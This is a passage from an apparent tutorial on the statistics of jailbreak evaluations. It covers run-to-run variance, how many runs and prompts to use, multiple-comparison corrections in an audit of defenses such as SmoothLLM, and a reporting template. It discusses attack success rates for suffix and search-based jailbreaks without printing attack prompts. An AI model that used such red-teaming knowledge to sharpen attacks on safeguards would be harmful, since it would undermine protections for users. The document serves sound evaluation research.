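To estimate these variances, the group runs each attack five times on the 100 prompts. The standard deviation of the five success rates is 6 points for both attacks, a variance of 0.0036. This figure combines $V_{\text{run}}$ with $V_{\text{rest}}/n$. The individual outcomes give a $V_{\text{rest}}$ of 0.12, so

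$$V_{\text{run}} = 0.0036 - \frac{0.12}{100} = 0.0024.$$

The pilot also gives a $V_{\text{prompt}}$ of 0.123 and an $r$ of 0.8.

A small pilot works well when chance affects each prompt independently. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 language models on 99 programming problems, five times each, and found that two or three runs were enough to estimate how much of the variance came from the problems and how much from repeated answers.

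Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, simulated five runs on 100 questions and estimated the noise between runs in two ways. The estimate from the five total scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the answers to individual questions. Wang warns that the question-level method fails when one seed affects every question, as a training seed does. A shared suffix also affects every prompt, so the group can estimate $V_{\text{run}}$ only from complete runs.

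Even with five runs of each attack, a measured standard deviation of 6 points is compatible with a true value from 4 to 11.5. With three runs of each, the range is 3.6 to 17. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, gives a similar example with simulated data, estimating one variance at 0.053 with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. The interval is so wide because the data contain only three or four examples of that source of variation.

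Few groups could do the 20 pilot runs that Colas and colleagues recommend, but a group that does fewer can plan more runs than the formula gives and check the spread again at the end. It can include the pilot runs in the final analysis if it bases the number of additional runs only on the pilot runs' spread, not on which attack is ahead.

### The number of runs

For a standard deviation of 6 points and $S$ runs per attack, the 95% interval on the difference extends $t\times 6\times\sqrt{2/S}$ points to each side, where $t$ is the multiplier for small samples:

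| Runs per attack | Multiplier | 95% interval on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.78 | ±13.6 points |
| 5 | 2.31 | ±8.8 points |
| 10 | 2.10 | ±5.6 points |
| 20 | 2.02 | ±3.8 points |

With three runs, an observed lead of 10 points would have an interval from −4 to 24. A study of that size would detect a true 10-point lead only about a third of the time.

These intervals cover only the 100 prompts in the benchmark. To make a claim about similar new prompts, the group adds the prompt term, which with ten runs raises the standard error of the difference from 2.7 to 3.5 points and widens the interval to about ±7. That standard error is just small enough to detect a 10-point difference with 80% power, so the group settles on ten runs of each attack. If the true standard deviation were 11.5 instead of 6, ten runs would leave an interval of ±11 even for the benchmark's own prompts.

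### More prompts or more runs?

The variances from the pilot give the standard error for other designs:

| Runs per attack | Prompts | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 8.8 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 7.1 points |
| 5 | 100 | 4.4 points |
| 5 | 400 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 100 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 400 | 2.6 points |

When prompts share a suffix, testing more of them takes little extra computation. A response of 500 tokens takes about 500 forward passes, so testing on 100 prompts adds less than 1% to the computation needed for the search. With a larger benchmark, the group could use 400 prompts and five runs for about half the computation. The interval would be slightly wider, ±7.7 points instead of ±7.0, because five runs give a poorer estimate of the spread. But beyond a few hundred prompts, nearly all of the remaining error comes from variation between runs.

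When every prompt has its own search, attacking a new prompt takes as much compute as repeating the attack on an old one, so it is better to use a fixed number of searches on new prompts. With the pilot's variances but no luck shared between prompts, one search on each of 100 prompts gives a standard error of 5.4 points. Ten searches on each of those prompts lower it to 2.7, and one search on each of 1,000 prompts lowers it to 1.7. Repeated runs are most useful once every prompt in the benchmark has been used.

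How much repetition helps also depends on what the study compares. Zhou and colleagues calculated that unlimited repetition would narrow the interval around one model's score by 14% for the typical model and by 23% at most. For a jailbreak attack, the most that repetition can narrow the interval depends on the correlation between repeated runs. This limit would be 21% for the genetic search on Vicuna, where the correlation is 0.62, and 45% for the rewriting search, where it is 0.30.

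Wang found that repetition helped much more when comparing two models on the same questions. On a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference was about 11 points without pairing or repetition, 8 points with either one alone, and 2 to 4 points with both. The two findings are compatible because pairing removes much of the variation between problems, and repetition then reduces most of what remains. Zhou and colleagues also used a low temperature, at which answers vary less. Neither study tested jailbreaks.

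Adding a second judge may help more than adding runs or prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) extends the variance formula to include judges and different wordings of their instructions. On 141 responses from a safety benchmark, the terms involving the judge made up 73% of the variance of the average score, while repeated calls contributed less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The study used saved responses, so it doesn't measure how much an attack's results vary by chance. When the same judge scores both attacks in a comparison, some of its error cancels, but only if it makes similar mistakes on both.

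### What one run can establish

If the group can do only one run, what it can conclude depends on how the attack works. One run with a separate search for each of 100 prompts contains 100 searches, which is enough for an ordinary confidence interval and a paired test between the attacks. It doesn't show which prompts the attack would succeed on again if it were rerun.

One run with a shared suffix supports a narrower claim. If the suffix breaks 60 of 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar prompts is 50% to 69%. That is enough to refute a claim that the defense stops all such attacks, but not to establish that X is generally better than Y.

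A very large difference can make further runs unnecessary, provided there is some independent evidence of how much runs vary. If the standard deviation between runs is 6 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 8.5, and chance would almost never produce a 40-point gap. But Meade and colleagues found a standard deviation of 30 points for shared suffixes on Llama 2. The difference would then have a standard deviation of 42 points, and a 40-point gap could easily arise by chance.

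One run of each attack can't show which situation applies, but two runs of each can be enough when the gap is this large. With a measured standard deviation of 6 points, the interval around an observed difference of 40 points would be about ±26 points, which excludes zero.

### Many comparisons at once

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, August 2026), an audit of defenses, illustrates current practice. It tested six defenses that alter or screen a prompt, or monitor the conversation, on six open models. It tested five of them on the same 100 single-message jailbreaks, which gives 30 comparisons with an undefended model. The audit names its statistical tests, uses Wilson intervals and states that it did not correct for the number of comparisons.

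In its most striking result, the defense SmoothLLM seemed to do harm. SmoothLLM sends the model several randomly altered copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote. On Phi-4, the ASR rose from 24% without the defense to 38% with it (p = 0.03). If no defense had any effect, 30 independent tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one false alarm 79% of the time. The true risk was lower here because four of the models refused every prompt without a defense, which made false alarms unlikely on those models. Ten tests on the other two models would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time.

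Colas and colleagues recommend correcting for multiple tests by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0017 for 30 tests and 0.005 for ten. The SmoothLLM result is not significant at either threshold. A different defense, which masks parts of the prompt and has the model fill them in, lowered the ASR on the Granite model from 56% to 28%. The reported test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00006, well below both thresholds.

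The audit also used a test for independent samples, although both sets of outcomes came from the same prompts. A paired test of the SmoothLLM result could give a p-value anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.10, depending on how many prompts changed outcome in each direction. If the two sets of outcomes agreed as closely as two runs of the genetic search, the p-value would be about 0.001, and the result would survive the correction after all. Pratap and colleagues released their records, so other researchers can run the paired test.

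No correction can make up for a baseline that was run only once. The audit included a filter that blocks improbable text. The ASR on Gemma was 0% without the filter and 5% with it. A filter can only block prompts, so the increase probably came from new random responses, the judge or some other difference between the two tests. Repeating the undefended test would have shown how much such differences can change the ASR.

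Correcting for many comparisons also takes more data. With 30 comparisons, telling a 50% success rate from a 60% one takes about 780 prompts per attack instead of 385. The group in the example avoids this by choosing X against Y as its one main comparison before seeing any results. It can still report other comparisons, labeled as exploratory.

### Where published checklists disagree

Published recommendations agree that papers should describe the judge and the attack's budget. They differ on randomness:

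| Source | Random seed | Repeated runs | Temperature of the target model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monteuuis and colleagues | Secondary | At least three seeds for an absolute ASR | Secondary |
| *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* | Record it | Repeat complete runs, or call differences descriptive | Record it |
| Beyer and colleagues | Not in the closing recommendations | Not in the closing recommendations | Sample realistically instead of using greedy decoding |
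| Miller | Not discussed | Repeat answers until their noise is small compared with differences between questions | Don't change it to reduce noise |

The stable ranking that Monteuuis and colleagues found supports treating the seed as secondary, but it is weak support for a general rule because it apparently comes from only ten prompts and no gradient-based attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* follows a safer rule. It makes no claims of statistical significance because it did not repeat its full experiment.

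Recording the seed takes no effort and helps others reproduce a run, but it does not show how much results vary. To judge that, readers need the number of complete runs and the result of each one. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* also recommends keeping the outcome for every request, which makes paired tests possible later. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking the judge by hand on about 100 responses for each new attack or defense.

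### A reporting template

For the comparison of X and Y, a complete report could fit in one table:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | X has a higher success rate than Y against one released model |
| Estimand | Mean ASR over runs, one response per prompt |
| Budget | Up to 6.4 million forward passes per run for each attack |
| Prompts | All 100 in the benchmark, the same for both attacks; 25 separate training requests |
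| Runs | 10 per attack, with seeds listed; number chosen from the spread in a five-run pilot |
| Target model | Exact version, conversation template, numerical precision and temperature |
| Judge | Same version and settings for both attacks; 100 responses per attack checked by hand |
| Result | X 61%, Y 50%, difference 11 points |
| Spread between runs | Standard deviation of 6 points for each attack; all 20 results listed |
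| 95% interval | 5 to 17 points on these prompts; 4 to 18 on similar new prompts |
| Comparisons | One, named in advance, so no correction |
| Not covered | Other models, other judges, retrained copies of the defense |
| Data released | Outcome for every prompt in every run |
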